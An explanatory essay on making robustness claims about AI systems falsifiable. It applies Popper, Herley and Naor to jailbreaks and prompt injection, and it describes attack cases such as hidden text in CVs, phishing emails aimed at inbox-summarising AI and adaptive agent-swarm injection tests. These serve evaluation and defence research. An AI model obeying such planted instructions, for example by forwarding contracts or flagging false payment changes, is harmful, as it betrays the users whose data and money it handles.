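# Can robustness claims about AI systems facing adaptive adversaries be made falsifiable?

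## Robustness claims, adaptive attackers and falsifiability

A robustness claim is a statement that an AI model, a defence or a whole system keeps behaving as intended under attack. Companies make such claims about their products, and researchers make them about defences they propose. Many now concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Robustness claims are harder to test than, for example, claims about a program's speed, because an attacker can study the defence and change method. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation, describable in advance, would contradict it. For many robustness claims, it is hard to say what that observation would be.

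### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and has instructed it never to name the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks outright, but when the reader asks for a short play in which the detective rehearses the final speech, it writes the murderer's name into the script. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) recorded that users were already wrapping requests in invented scenarios within months of ChatGPT's release.

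In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material a model reads in order to redirect it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a simple case. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate has added hidden text telling the system to approve the application. If the model acts on that text, the candidate has given an order to a system they cannot log in to. Greshake and colleagues called this "indirect" prompt injection because, in 2023, "prompt injection" mostly meant users attacking the model they were using. Many later writers drop "indirect".

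Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different victims. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as the user working against the designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. Jailbreaks therefore mostly concern content that could harm the public, whereas injections harm particular people, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

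Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model does not separate instructions from data. David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop SQL injection by writing queries that keep commands and stored values apart, since a database engine treats the two differently. A language model gets a recruiter's instruction and a candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and warns readers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" the attack.

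A successful injection can do much more damage through an agent, a system in which a model also uses tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service, than through a chatbot that can only produce text. David C's rule of thumb is that the harm can be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. More tools also give attackers more places to plant instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that when agents draw on outside data sources, the attack surface extends well beyond what a single user might type. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that the more Atlas's browser agent, which can click and type on the user's behalf, helps its user, the more valuable a target it becomes.

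### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned much of what they know about testing robustness claims, and about how easily the tests mislead, from work on image classifiers, programs that assign an image to a category such as "panda". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The same change could mislead a second network trained on different images. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The usual formal definition requires that the classifier get the altered image wrong and that the distance between the original and altered images, by some agreed measure, stay below a small bound ε (epsilon).

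Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples with simple arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that all the shifts move the total in the same direction. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. No pixel changes by more than ε, so people don't notice the change, but the combined effect grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. Instead of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to increase the network's error. On one photograph, an ε of 0.007,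 about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, changed the network's answer.

Small adversarial perturbations still fool image classifiers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) tries to explain why. It starts with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, though a classifier gets only one of them right.

Ordinary testing misses such failures because it samples cases rather than searching for ones that fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. But an attacker doesn't choose cases at random and may go straight to one that fails.

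Goodfellow and colleagues had found something similar when they tried to remove the weakness through training. Their network misread 89.4% of adversarial images of handwritten digits. Training with random noise of comparable size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial images cut the error rate to 17.9%. That was real progress, but this figure is for images made by the same method the researchers had used in training, so it doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker who chose a different one.

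### Static attack sets and adaptive attacks

A static attack set is a fixed list of attack inputs written before the defence under test or without regard to it. Such lists take few resources to run, and two laboratories can run the same one. But suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks a few notorious phrases, then tests it on last year's list of injections, most of which contain those phrases. The filter will score almost perfectly. An attacker who knows about the filter will word the instruction differently, and David C points out that there are infinitely many ways to do so.

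*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, gives the standard definition of an adaptive attack. It is an attack "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. The defender therefore can't design the defence around the attack in advance. If the developers change the defence after the test, even to fix what the test exposed, the earlier attack no longer counts as adaptive, and somebody has to attack the new version with knowledge of how it has changed.

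Testers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a person, a rule or another model judges to have been achieved in a test. This rate can depend heavily on the choice of attack, as Nasr and colleagues found when they examined two defences. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The ASR was as low as 1% with the static attacks that came with a standard set of agent tasks, but rose above 95% for both defences with an automated search that adapted its attacks. Other published defences have had much the same results.

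The threat model in Athalye and colleagues' definition is a claim's description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. An attacker with white-box access can inspect everything inside the model, including its parameters, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be text alone or include the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token.

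An attacker with black-box access may still know how the defence works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, where they allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input would qualify as such a secret, but the general design of a filter would not. A test in which the attackers know nothing of that design therefore leaves out the relevant adversary, one who knows it.

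### What it takes to refute a claim

The idea that a respectable claim should be open to refutation owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls comparing two sorts of theory in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear shifted slightly outwards. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the plates with others taken at night. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been refuted. By contrast, when Popper once described to the psychologist Alfred Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, Adler explained it easily, citing "thousandfold experience". Popper came to see this ease as the problem with the theory, because an Adlerian could account for whatever a patient did, and so no behaviour could count against it.

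In its simple form, Popper's criterion is that a theory is not scientific if no conceivable event could refute it. He added the practical condition that people must lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand and agree which observable situations would mean that the theory had failed (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). One genuine counterexample refutes a universal statement, but no number of favourable cases can prove it. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in security, where an attacker needs only one way past a defence to show that it can fail, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

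Carlini and colleagues apply Popper's demand for falsifiability to the testing of defences. They write that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable. It is trivially falsifiable if "robust" means robust to anything, since an attacker with unlimited powers could alter the model's parameters. It is unfalsifiable if its authors can respond to every successful attack by deciding that they never meant that sort of attacker. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare this vagueness to the statement that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which cannot be refuted until someone defines a true Scotsman.

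By contrast, Athalye and colleagues give an example of a well-specified claim: an image classifier has 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256. An attack within those limits that lowers accuracy to 60% would prove the claim false.

A falsifiable claim can still be false. Popper kept the two questions apart, writing that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. He also held that favourable evidence should count only when it comes from a serious attempt at refutation. There are therefore three questions to ask about a robustness claim: whether anything could refute it, whether anyone has tested it hard, and whether it is true.

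The CV-scoring system illustrates all three. The claim that hidden text in a CV never changes the score could be refuted by submitting the same CV with and without hidden text, several times each because a model's output can vary between runs, and finding that the scores differ systematically. How hard the claim has been tested depends on the attacks tried. A hundred old injections from a public list would be a weak test compared with a month's work by skilled people who know the system's design. Whether the claim is true depends on every CV that anyone could write, including those nobody has tried, so it could survive the month's work and still be false, or be true without ever having been tested. If the seller had claimed only that the system is "hardened" against hidden text, even a successful attack might not refute the claim, because the seller could reply that "hardened" never meant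 immune.

### An email assistant that "resists prompt injection"

Suppose a small company sells an email assistant built on a large language model. The assistant summarises an employee's inbox each morning, drafts replies, searches old messages and attachments, and can send mail on the employee's behalf. Anyone can put text in front of it by emailing the employee. The company states on its product page that the assistant "resists prompt injection". Real developers use this verb too, as in the title of OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

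Real attackers also target AI systems. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails contained an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden instructions that could lead an AI system summarising the inbox to present the message as legitimate or urgent. In another case that Barracuda described, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI to list a false priority task, a change to a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

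Suppose a customer hires testers to check the maker's statement. One of their emails gets a false "urgent" line into the morning summary, but no data leaves the company, and the maker calls this a summarising error. Another gets the assistant to forward a contract to a stranger once in five thousand attempts, and the maker replies that "resists" never meant "always prevents". A third attack works every time, but the testers had studied the design of the assistant's filter, and the maker objects that real criminals would not have had that advantage. The maker may be right about some of this, but none of it can be settled from the wording on the product page. What result, written down before the testers began, would have shown the statement to be false?

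## Which security claims an observation can refute

Some security claims have a logical form that no test result could contradict. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) identifies which ones. The paper is about ordinary computer security, and most of its examples concern passwords, but its argument relies on little besides logic, so it applies equally well to the email assistant.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

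An observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. If a thief guesses a bank password and empties the account, the password was too weak. If ten years pass without a theft, the password may be strong, or no thief may have tried to guess it. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't show whether the password was strong.

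Protection concerns the future, usually with no end date. A claim that some event will occur, with no time limit, can be verified but not falsified. For example, a correct guess would verify the claim "Somebody will guess this password", but no number of years without one can refute it, because a correct guess could still come later.

Now let Y be the set of all passwords that will in fact keep the account safe. Nobody can ever observe that a password belongs to Y, so Herley calls the set untestable. Let X be the set of passwords with some recommended property, such as having more than 40 random characters. Two claims about X and Y are easy to confuse:

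- X is sufficient for security, meaning that every password in X is also in Y (X ⊂ Y). A thief who guesses a single password in X refutes this.
- X is necessary for security, meaning that every password in Y is also in X (Y ⊂ X). To refute this, somebody would have to produce a secure password that lacks the property. Since nobody can observe that a password is secure, nobody can produce the counterexample.

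An observation can refute some security advice about AI agents, but not all of it. Suppose a consultant says that an email assistant cannot leak documents if it asks the user before sending anything. One leak from an assistant that asks would prove the consultant wrong. But if the consultant says that any assistant that doesn't ask is insecure, a company could run one for years without a leak, and the consultant could still reply that the leak hasn't happened yet.

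People easily mistake a sufficient security measure for a necessary one, because the same evidence seems to support both claims, and no later observation can expose the error. For example, using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to the others. If it were also necessary, a person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which Cormac Herley compares to memorising pi to 1,362 places. In an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he said that experts took decades to find out how much of their password advice was wrong, because unfalsifiable claims had cut them off from feedback. He suggested that managers describe, for any policy, the evidence that would convince them it was a mistake.

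A mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem, because it rests on assumptions about the attacker. Some are about what the attacker cannot do, such as complete a certain computation in time. If such an assumption is wrong, a successful attack will expose it. Others are about what the attacker can do, such as obtain the file of scrambled passwords. If no attacker can ever do that, no observation will reveal the error, and people will keep using a defence they don't need.

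Herley argues that two kinds of security claim are unfalsifiable: claims that a measure is necessary, and claims that a measure improves security when no observable outcome has improved. Herley explicitly limits the conclusion to these two kinds, although the paper's title might suggest that it covers all security claims. A successful attack can refute any claim that a defence is sufficient. Most robustness claims are of this sort, since a developer who says that a model resists jailbreaks is claiming that its safeguards are sufficient. Herley's argument doesn't apply to such a claim, and if it can't be refuted, the likely cause is vague wording.

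Claims about AI systems mostly take one of four forms, though a sentence on a product page may mix them.

| Form | Example | What refutes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | No attack in class A works | One success by an attack in class A | A hard search through class A that finds no success |
| Rate | Attackers achieve fewer than 1% of their goals | A rate clearly above 1% under the stated conditions | A rate clearly below 1% against strong attackers |
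| Comparative | This filter improves security | No difference under conditions where the filter should help | Fewer successes with the filter than without it, against attackers who adapt to it |
| Open-ended pessimistic | Every model can be broken | Nothing, unless the claim has a limit on time or effort | Each further model that attackers break |

### Universal claims

A universal claim is the easiest to refute if its author names the class of attacks it covers. For example, *RAISED* (2026) proposes a way to train agents to withstand prompt injection, but it claims robustness only to static injections and leaves robustness to adaptive ones as an open question. A successful adaptive attack would therefore not contradict its claims.

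The class also has to include the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that a system may pass a test because it rejects the particular outcomes the testers tried to bring about, yet remain vulnerable to others. The paper is mainly about injections that lead to an answer much like the legitimate one but containing a factual error or private information. Testers who only tried to make the email assistant forward documents would not learn whether a hidden instruction could change one figure in the morning summary, so their results could support only a claim about forwarding.

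Even when the class is well defined, a counterexample refutes the claim only if people accept it. Popper acknowledged that in practice an apparent counterexample may be a measurement error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach under agreed rules and a court may later overturn. For the email assistant, the observation might be that a certain email caused it to send a contract to an outside address on a certain date. A mail log would persuade most people of that, but they would find it harder to agree on whether a chatbot's answer was harmful enough to count as a jailbreak.

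Willison (2025) rejects the argument, which he often hears in discussions of prompt injection, that universal security claims are unrealistic and a high success rate is enough. Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, protect a program completely. If a programmer applies them incorrectly, fixing the mistake restores complete protection. Willison adds that if these measures were only 99% effective, nothing people do with relational databases online would be safe.

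Willison's standard is a fix that works every time "when applied correctly". For parameterised queries, anyone can check that condition by reading the program, without knowing whether an attack succeeded. A seller who says that an AI filter works "when properly configured" needs a similar check. Otherwise, the seller could blame any successful attack on poor configuration.

### Rates and certificates

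Jung and Szyller (2026) explain in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one adversarial example cannot falsify an empirical robustness claim about an image classifier, because the reported figure already allows for individual failures. Likewise, suppose the email assistant's maker claims that attackers achieve fewer than 1% of their goals. Testers who achieved one goal in a thousand would not refute the claim, but if they achieved 40, the maker could hardly defend it, provided the claim covered those kinds of goals and attacks.

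The results for *SIEVE* (2025), a defence for agents against prompt injection, show how much that condition matters. With a standard set of injections, the attack success rate (ASR) was 5.94%. The researchers then gave an attacking model the defence's scoring policy, its decision threshold, and a record of how it had handled each original injection. The attacking model rewrote each injection once, and the ASR rose to 7.5%. A claim that the ASR is below 7% would therefore hold for the standard injections but not for the rewritten ones. Neither figure measures the success rate of an attacker who rewrites each injection fifty times.

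A developer can make the stronger claim that no attacker within a stated budget achieves more than 1% of the goals. A single success still wouldn't refute this, because the claim is about rates. But it covers every attacker, so one team that kept to the budget and achieved 4% would refute it, even if ten other teams had achieved nothing, provided there were enough attempts to rule out luck.

A system with a low attack success rate may also have a concentrated weakness. Jung and Szyller note that a figure like 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. An assistant that gives way on 1% of goals might fail more or less at random, or it might fail every time the instruction sits in a calendar invitation. In the second case, an attacker who discovers the pattern can succeed at will despite the low overall rate.

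A robustness certificate guarantees that, for a particular image, no change within a stated distance, the certified radius, will alter the classifier's answer. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample inside the radius would falsify this guarantee. They looked for one in two certified defences and found none. A certified claim is therefore a universal claim about an exactly defined class of attacks. A counterexample would show that the running program fails to meet the assumptions of the theorem behind the certificate, for instance because the computer rounds its numbers, but the theorem itself would still hold.

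### Claims of improvement

"This filter improves security" can be harder to refute than the bolder-sounding "this filter stops prompt injection". Herley considers the obvious test of comparing people who use a security measure with people who don't. If the users suffer less harm, the claim that the measure improves security holds, and if they suffer more, it is false. But if there is no difference, someone who believes in the measure can offer several reasonable explanations without giving up the claim.

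A security measure may be useful even if users with it fall victim as often as users without it. It may be a second line of defence, which matters only when the first fails. Attackers may have found an easier route for now and turn to this one later. Or attacks may be too rare for the comparison to show a difference. If one user in a million falls victim each year, a measure that halves the risk will prevent about one case every two years among a million users.

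The maker of the email assistant could give all of these explanations if its filter seemed to do nothing. The model behind the filter may already ignore most injections, attackers may be using attachments that the filter doesn't scan, and most inboxes may never receive an injection. Any of these might be true, but if the maker can always fall back on one of them, no result counts against the filter.

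Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. If outcomes under those conditions are the same with and without the measure, the claim is false. The conditions must be definite enough for someone to show that they were met. Herley's example of one that isn't is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", since nobody could show convincingly that an attacker had been motivated enough. The claim that a measure is a "best practice" can't be refuted this way either, because it doesn't specify what the measure does.

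People who test AI systems have an advantage over people who study passwords because they can create the conditions themselves. *PromptArmor* (2025) tested a filter for agents using an automated attacker that generates injections and improves them based on how well they work. The researchers ran the attacker once against agents without the filter and once against agents with it, then took the five most successful attack templates from each run. The filter kept the attack success rate low against both sets. If it had made no difference, the result would have refuted the paper's claim, at least for this attacker, these tasks and GPT-4.1. The attacks from the second run are more informative because the attacker developed them against the filter.

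Such a test does not show whether the filter reduces losses in ordinary use. Herley discusses the same gap with passwords. We can define a password's security as the number of guesses it withstands and measure that with a cracking tool, but the result is relevant to theft only if thieves try guessing. The claim that they will is again a prediction without a time limit. Similarly, a lower attack success rate in the laboratory shows that the filter would help if attackers like the simulated one appeared.

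OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that its goal was to make the Atlas browser agent "meaningfully more secure with every iteration", but did not say what would show that an iteration had failed. One could test this by giving equally skilled teams the same amount of time to attack the old version and the new one, with each team adapting its attacks to the version it was given. Replaying old attacks against the new version would not be enough, because OpenAI trains new versions on the attacks it has already found.

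OpenAI's advice to Atlas users is closer to being testable. OpenAI warns against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", on the grounds that wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. A tester could plant the same injections for agents with broad and narrow instructions, and see whether fewer attacks succeed when the instructions are narrow.

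### Claims that every model can be broken

Pessimistic claims about AI security are often unfalsifiable too. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C reaches a similar conclusion in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Both statements are hedged, but some people claim more bluntly that every model can be broken and that prompt injection will never be solved.

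One successful attack proves that a given model can be broken, but no number of failed attacks can refute this, because an untried attack may work. Nobody can prove the claim "Every model can be broken" either, because it covers all models, including future ones. *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) describes the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins's analysis of statements of this form, such as "For every metal there is a melting point". A metal that is still solid at the highest temperature a laboratory can reach may melt at a higher one, and nobody can test every metal. Watkins argued that such statements are neither falsifiable nor verifiable as long as the range of things they cover is unlimited.

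Observation cannot refute the claim that "prompt injection will never be solved." A counterexample would be a defence that stops every injection, including those not yet written, and nobody can observe that a defence does this. The claim that one does belongs to Herley's untestable set. A proof might establish it, subject to the proof's assumptions. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that certain defences are impossible.

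An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, and there may be good reasons to believe it. David C's reason is that language models, as they are now built, don't separate instructions from data, though a different design might. David C mentions the Memory Tagging Extension, a feature of ARM processors that labels memory by its purpose and enforces the separation. If somebody built a language model that enforced an equally strict separation, this reason would no longer apply to that model, and the pessimist would need another one.

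To make the prediction falsifiable, the pessimist has to limit the attackers' time or effort. One might predict that five skilled people who know the design can, within 100 hours, get a hidden instruction past any email assistant now on sale. A single assistant that resisted the team for the full 100 hours would refute this. The same result would support a claim by the assistant's maker that it could withstand such a team. The optimist and the pessimist would then be disagreeing about the result of a test.

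### Falsification by public challenge

Cryptographers also rely on claims they cannot prove, usually that some computation is too hard for an attacker. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines a cryptographer who is asked what the security of her new digital signature scheme depends on. She names an assumption that is hardly different from "this scheme is secure". Naor proposes judging such assumptions by how hard it would be to show they are false, if they are.

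The assumptions have the form "for problems of size n, no attacker running for time t or less succeeds with probability greater than ε." Naor wants the designer to publish a challenge that somebody could solve if the assumption were false, and whose solution is easy to check. In the model case, factoring, the designer publishes the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can announce them. Others can check the answer by multiplying, so nobody has to trust the designer or the solver.

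A challenge that publishes only one number can fail to expose a false assumption. Suppose the assumption is that no one can factor more than 1% of such numbers within the time limit, and somebody discovers a method that works for 2% of them. The assumption is false, but the published number is probably among the 98% that the method can't factor. The challenge therefore has to offer many numbers, roughly in proportion to 1/ε, and let the solver choose which to factor. Naor avoids printing a long list by publishing a short mathematical condition that many numbers satisfy and accepting the factors of any one of them.

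Naor calls an assumption "efficiently falsifiable" if the challenge remains quick to produce and check even when ε is tiny, and "falsifiable" if the work may grow with 1/ε. An assumption is only "somewhat falsifiable" if checking it may require running the attacker's program. The security of most signature and encryption schemes, when treated as an assumption itself, is somewhat falsifiable because their attackers are adaptive. Someone attacking a signature scheme may request signatures on chosen messages, base each request on earlier replies, and then choose which message to forge a signature for. A printed challenge cannot include replies to requests that aren't known in advance, so the checker has to run the attack and answer the requests as the system would.

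In a counterpart for language models, a developer might publish a model's parameters, settings and instructions, leaving a blank in the instructions for a secret string. The developer claims that no input below a certain length gets the model to print the secret in more than 1% of runs. Attackers practise on their own copies, using secrets they have made up. When one of them announces an input that works, anybody can check it by filling the blank with fresh random strings, running the model several thousand times and counting how often the secret appears. In Naor's terms, the claim would be at least somewhat falsifiable. If nobody but the developer could run the model, outsiders would have to trust the developer's report of the result, and Naor prefers challenges that need no trusted party.

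The check is simple because a program can recognise the secret string, as it could a payment to a particular account. No such test exists for harmful advice, so many claims about jailbreaks resemble the assumptions that Naor leaves outside all the categories, for which it is unclear whether the attacker has won.

A factoring challenge is a sample of the problem an attacker has to solve, but a challenge to extract a secret string from a model is less representative, because the model might never reveal the string and still forward a contract to a stranger. Extracting the string would refute the claim about secrets, but failure to extract it would be poor evidence about anything else.

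Naor found that the order of "every" and "some" can also make a claim untestable. Certain cryptographic claims have the form "for every program of one sort there is a program of another sort". A critic can exhibit the first program but can't show that the second doesn't exist. A developer's promise that for every attack there is a fix has the same form. If a critic exhibits an attack, the developer can always say that the fix is coming.

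Even a good challenge doesn't show how much work the solver did. Naor acknowledges that someone with more computing power than the designer allowed for could solve one by brute force without contradicting the formal assumption. The secret-string challenge also has this limitation, because the winning input looks the same whether finding it took an afternoon or a year.

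## Naming the attacker: threat models, budgets and what developers say

Nobody can tell from a successful attack input how much work went into finding it, so whether the attack counts against a claim depends on what the claim's author said about the attacker beforehand. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, and warned that a defence without one is often unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. The maker of the email assistant had not stated a threat model, so it could object afterwards that the testers had studied its filter.

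A stated threat model also limits which attacks critics can count as breaking a defence. Suppose researchers claim that a classifier is robust to changes with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of at most 1.5. A critic fools the classifier by shifting all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 each, which gives an L2 norm of 2.8. Carlini and colleagues would call this useful research but not a break of the defence, because the change is larger than the claim covers.

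The critic has still refuted the designers' claim, in effect, that the attacker they describe is the one who matters, though not their claim that the system withstands that attacker. Herley points out that a system can meet every goal its designers set and still come to harm when an attacker steps outside their model. For example, if the email assistant's maker considered only instructions in the body of a message, the assistant could pass every test and then forward a contract because of a line in an attached spreadsheet.

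### Worst-case loss within a bound

For image classifiers, a single expression can capture most of a threat model. Carlini and colleagues define the worst-case loss as

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ]

where the maximum runs over every x′ with D(x, x′) < ε, and the average E runs over pairs (x, y) drawn from X.

Here x is a photograph and y is its correct label. The attacker replaces x with an altered version x′, and the classifier f outputs f(x′). The loss L measures how wrong that output is. D(x, x′) is the distance between the two images, for instance the largest change to any single pixel, and the attacker must keep it below ε. The maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause within that limit. E averages this loss over photographs and labels from X, the kind of data the classifier has to handle.

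Suppose L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the testers have 1,000 photographs. If 100 of them can each be changed within ε so that the classifier gets them wrong, the worst-case loss is 0.1, which means the classifier has 90% accuracy under attack.

Testers can rarely calculate the maximum because there are too many altered images to try. Instead, they run attacks and record the worst result, which can't exceed the true maximum. A result above the claimed loss therefore refutes the claim, but a lower result doesn't confirm it. If an attack causes errors on only 30 of the photographs, the true maximum could be 0.03 or 0.6.

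Carlini and colleagues also measure the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds, averaged over all the photographs. This shows how much an attacker has to do to cause a given amount of damage, whereas the worst-case loss shows how much damage an attacker can cause within given limits. People who test language models face the same choice when they decide whether to report an attack's success rate or the resources an attack needs to succeed.

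Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the distance bound is a highly limited threat model. They defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails under such narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

### Why text has no such bound

For images, the bound on distance both limits the attacker and keeps the right answer the same, since a panda with every pixel changed slightly is still a panda. No agreed measure of distance between texts does both. Adding the word "not" to an email can reverse its meaning, while rewriting every sentence may leave the meaning unchanged. An attacker who writes to the email assistant also has no original text to stay close to. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar problem in malware detection, where the size of a change to a program does not matter as long as the program evades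 the detector and still does harm.

A threat model for text therefore has to limit the attacker's search and define success separately. It can specify the attacker's access to the model, number of queries, computing power, knowledge of the defence and permitted goals. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind technical report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show how much the result can depend on these choices.

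They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a user while an attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the model to record a blood pressure reading in a health tracker. The attacker can write text into the last tool response the model reads. An attempt succeeds if the model calls the target tool with all the right arguments, allowing only tiny differences in wording. The attacker consists of 16 AI agents that share notes and get up to 20 attempts each, for a maximum of 320. A model "resists" a scenario if every attempt fails.

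Measured robustness depended heavily on the number of queries counted. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the strongest swarm in 87% of the scenarios when Kurakin and colleagues counted only the first 150 queries, but in 66% when they counted all 320.

However, a limit on queries alone doesn't specify the attacker. Three weaker Gemini models, each running the swarm with 150 queries, failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

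The attacker's access also matters, and it can vary even among black-box attackers. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether attackers do better when they can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon resisted attack in every scenario when its reasoning was hidden and in 92% of scenarios when it was visible.

An attacker's knowledge can also grow during a test. Kurakin and colleagues had Argon, which started with no list of known strategies, attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini resisted the attack in 35% of scenarios when Argon kept no record of what worked, but in only 5% when Argon could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios. The limit was 150 queries per scenario in both cases, so a developer who reported only that limit would leave out what differed between the two tests.

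The attacker's goals in these tests were mostly harmless. Kurakin and colleagues chose them because a model may be willing to follow hidden instructions but refuse actions that look dangerous, so a test with dangerous goals could make it seem better at resisting injections than it is. They add that a series of innocent-looking actions can amount to an attack. But the email assistant's customer can't learn from their figures how often a stranger would obtain a contract.

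The swarm also received a score after each attempt, with partial credit for calling the right tool with the wrong arguments. Most criminals would lack this advantage, since somebody who emails a stranger's assistant may see nothing unless the attack works. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a threat model closer to that situation, in which the attacker doesn't know the user's conversation history. An injection therefore has to work across many histories to succeed often. Within that restriction, Google makes its attacks as strong as it can, because weak attacks are a poor test of how susceptible a system is.

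Anyone can check a limit on distance by comparing the original image with the altered one, but checking a limit on search requires a record of the search. If the testers don't log their queries and hours, the developer can claim that they exceeded the limit, and the testers can't prove otherwise.

Vague limits cause the same trouble. Herley discussed the phrase "sufficiently motivated attacker" in claims that a security measure is necessary, but it is just as vague in a claim of robustness. If a maker says that its assistant withstands all but the most determined attackers, it can count anyone who breaks the assistant among them, so a successful attack doesn't refute the claim. "Realistic attacker" has a similar problem unless the maker specifies the attacker's resources. A limit of 40 hours and 5,000 queries may be arbitrary, but even opponents can agree on whether a team kept to it.

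### The dispute over budgets

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They explain that security researchers usually assume a capable attacker, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the weakness of the attacker. They accept that some defences are secure only because breaking them would take too much computation, but in cryptography that means more than current technology can deliver. They don't consider a defence comparably secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

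This approach makes claims easier to refute, because the defender can't reply that the attackers spent too much. But it treats all broken defences alike. An email assistant that took specialists a month to break would get the same verdict as one broken in ten minutes, although a customer would have good reason to prefer the first.

The alternative is to state robustness as the cost of breaking a system. SecurityWeek takes this view in an article on Google DeepMind's attempts to harden Gemini, describing the realistic purpose of cybersecurity as making attacks harder and more costly. Herley offers some support, noting that attackers seldom adapt for free and that attack models that account for attackers' costs are very useful in practice.

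A claim about cost can be falsifiable. The claim "Nobody can make this assistant forward a document for less than $20,000" covers every attacker, and one cheaper success would refute it. But a success rate is a poor substitute for a cost. SecurityWeek reports that Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated attack that tries many injections and keeps refining the promising ones, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. If an attacker could keep trying with the same chance of success each time, that drop would raise the average number of tries needed only from about one to just under two.

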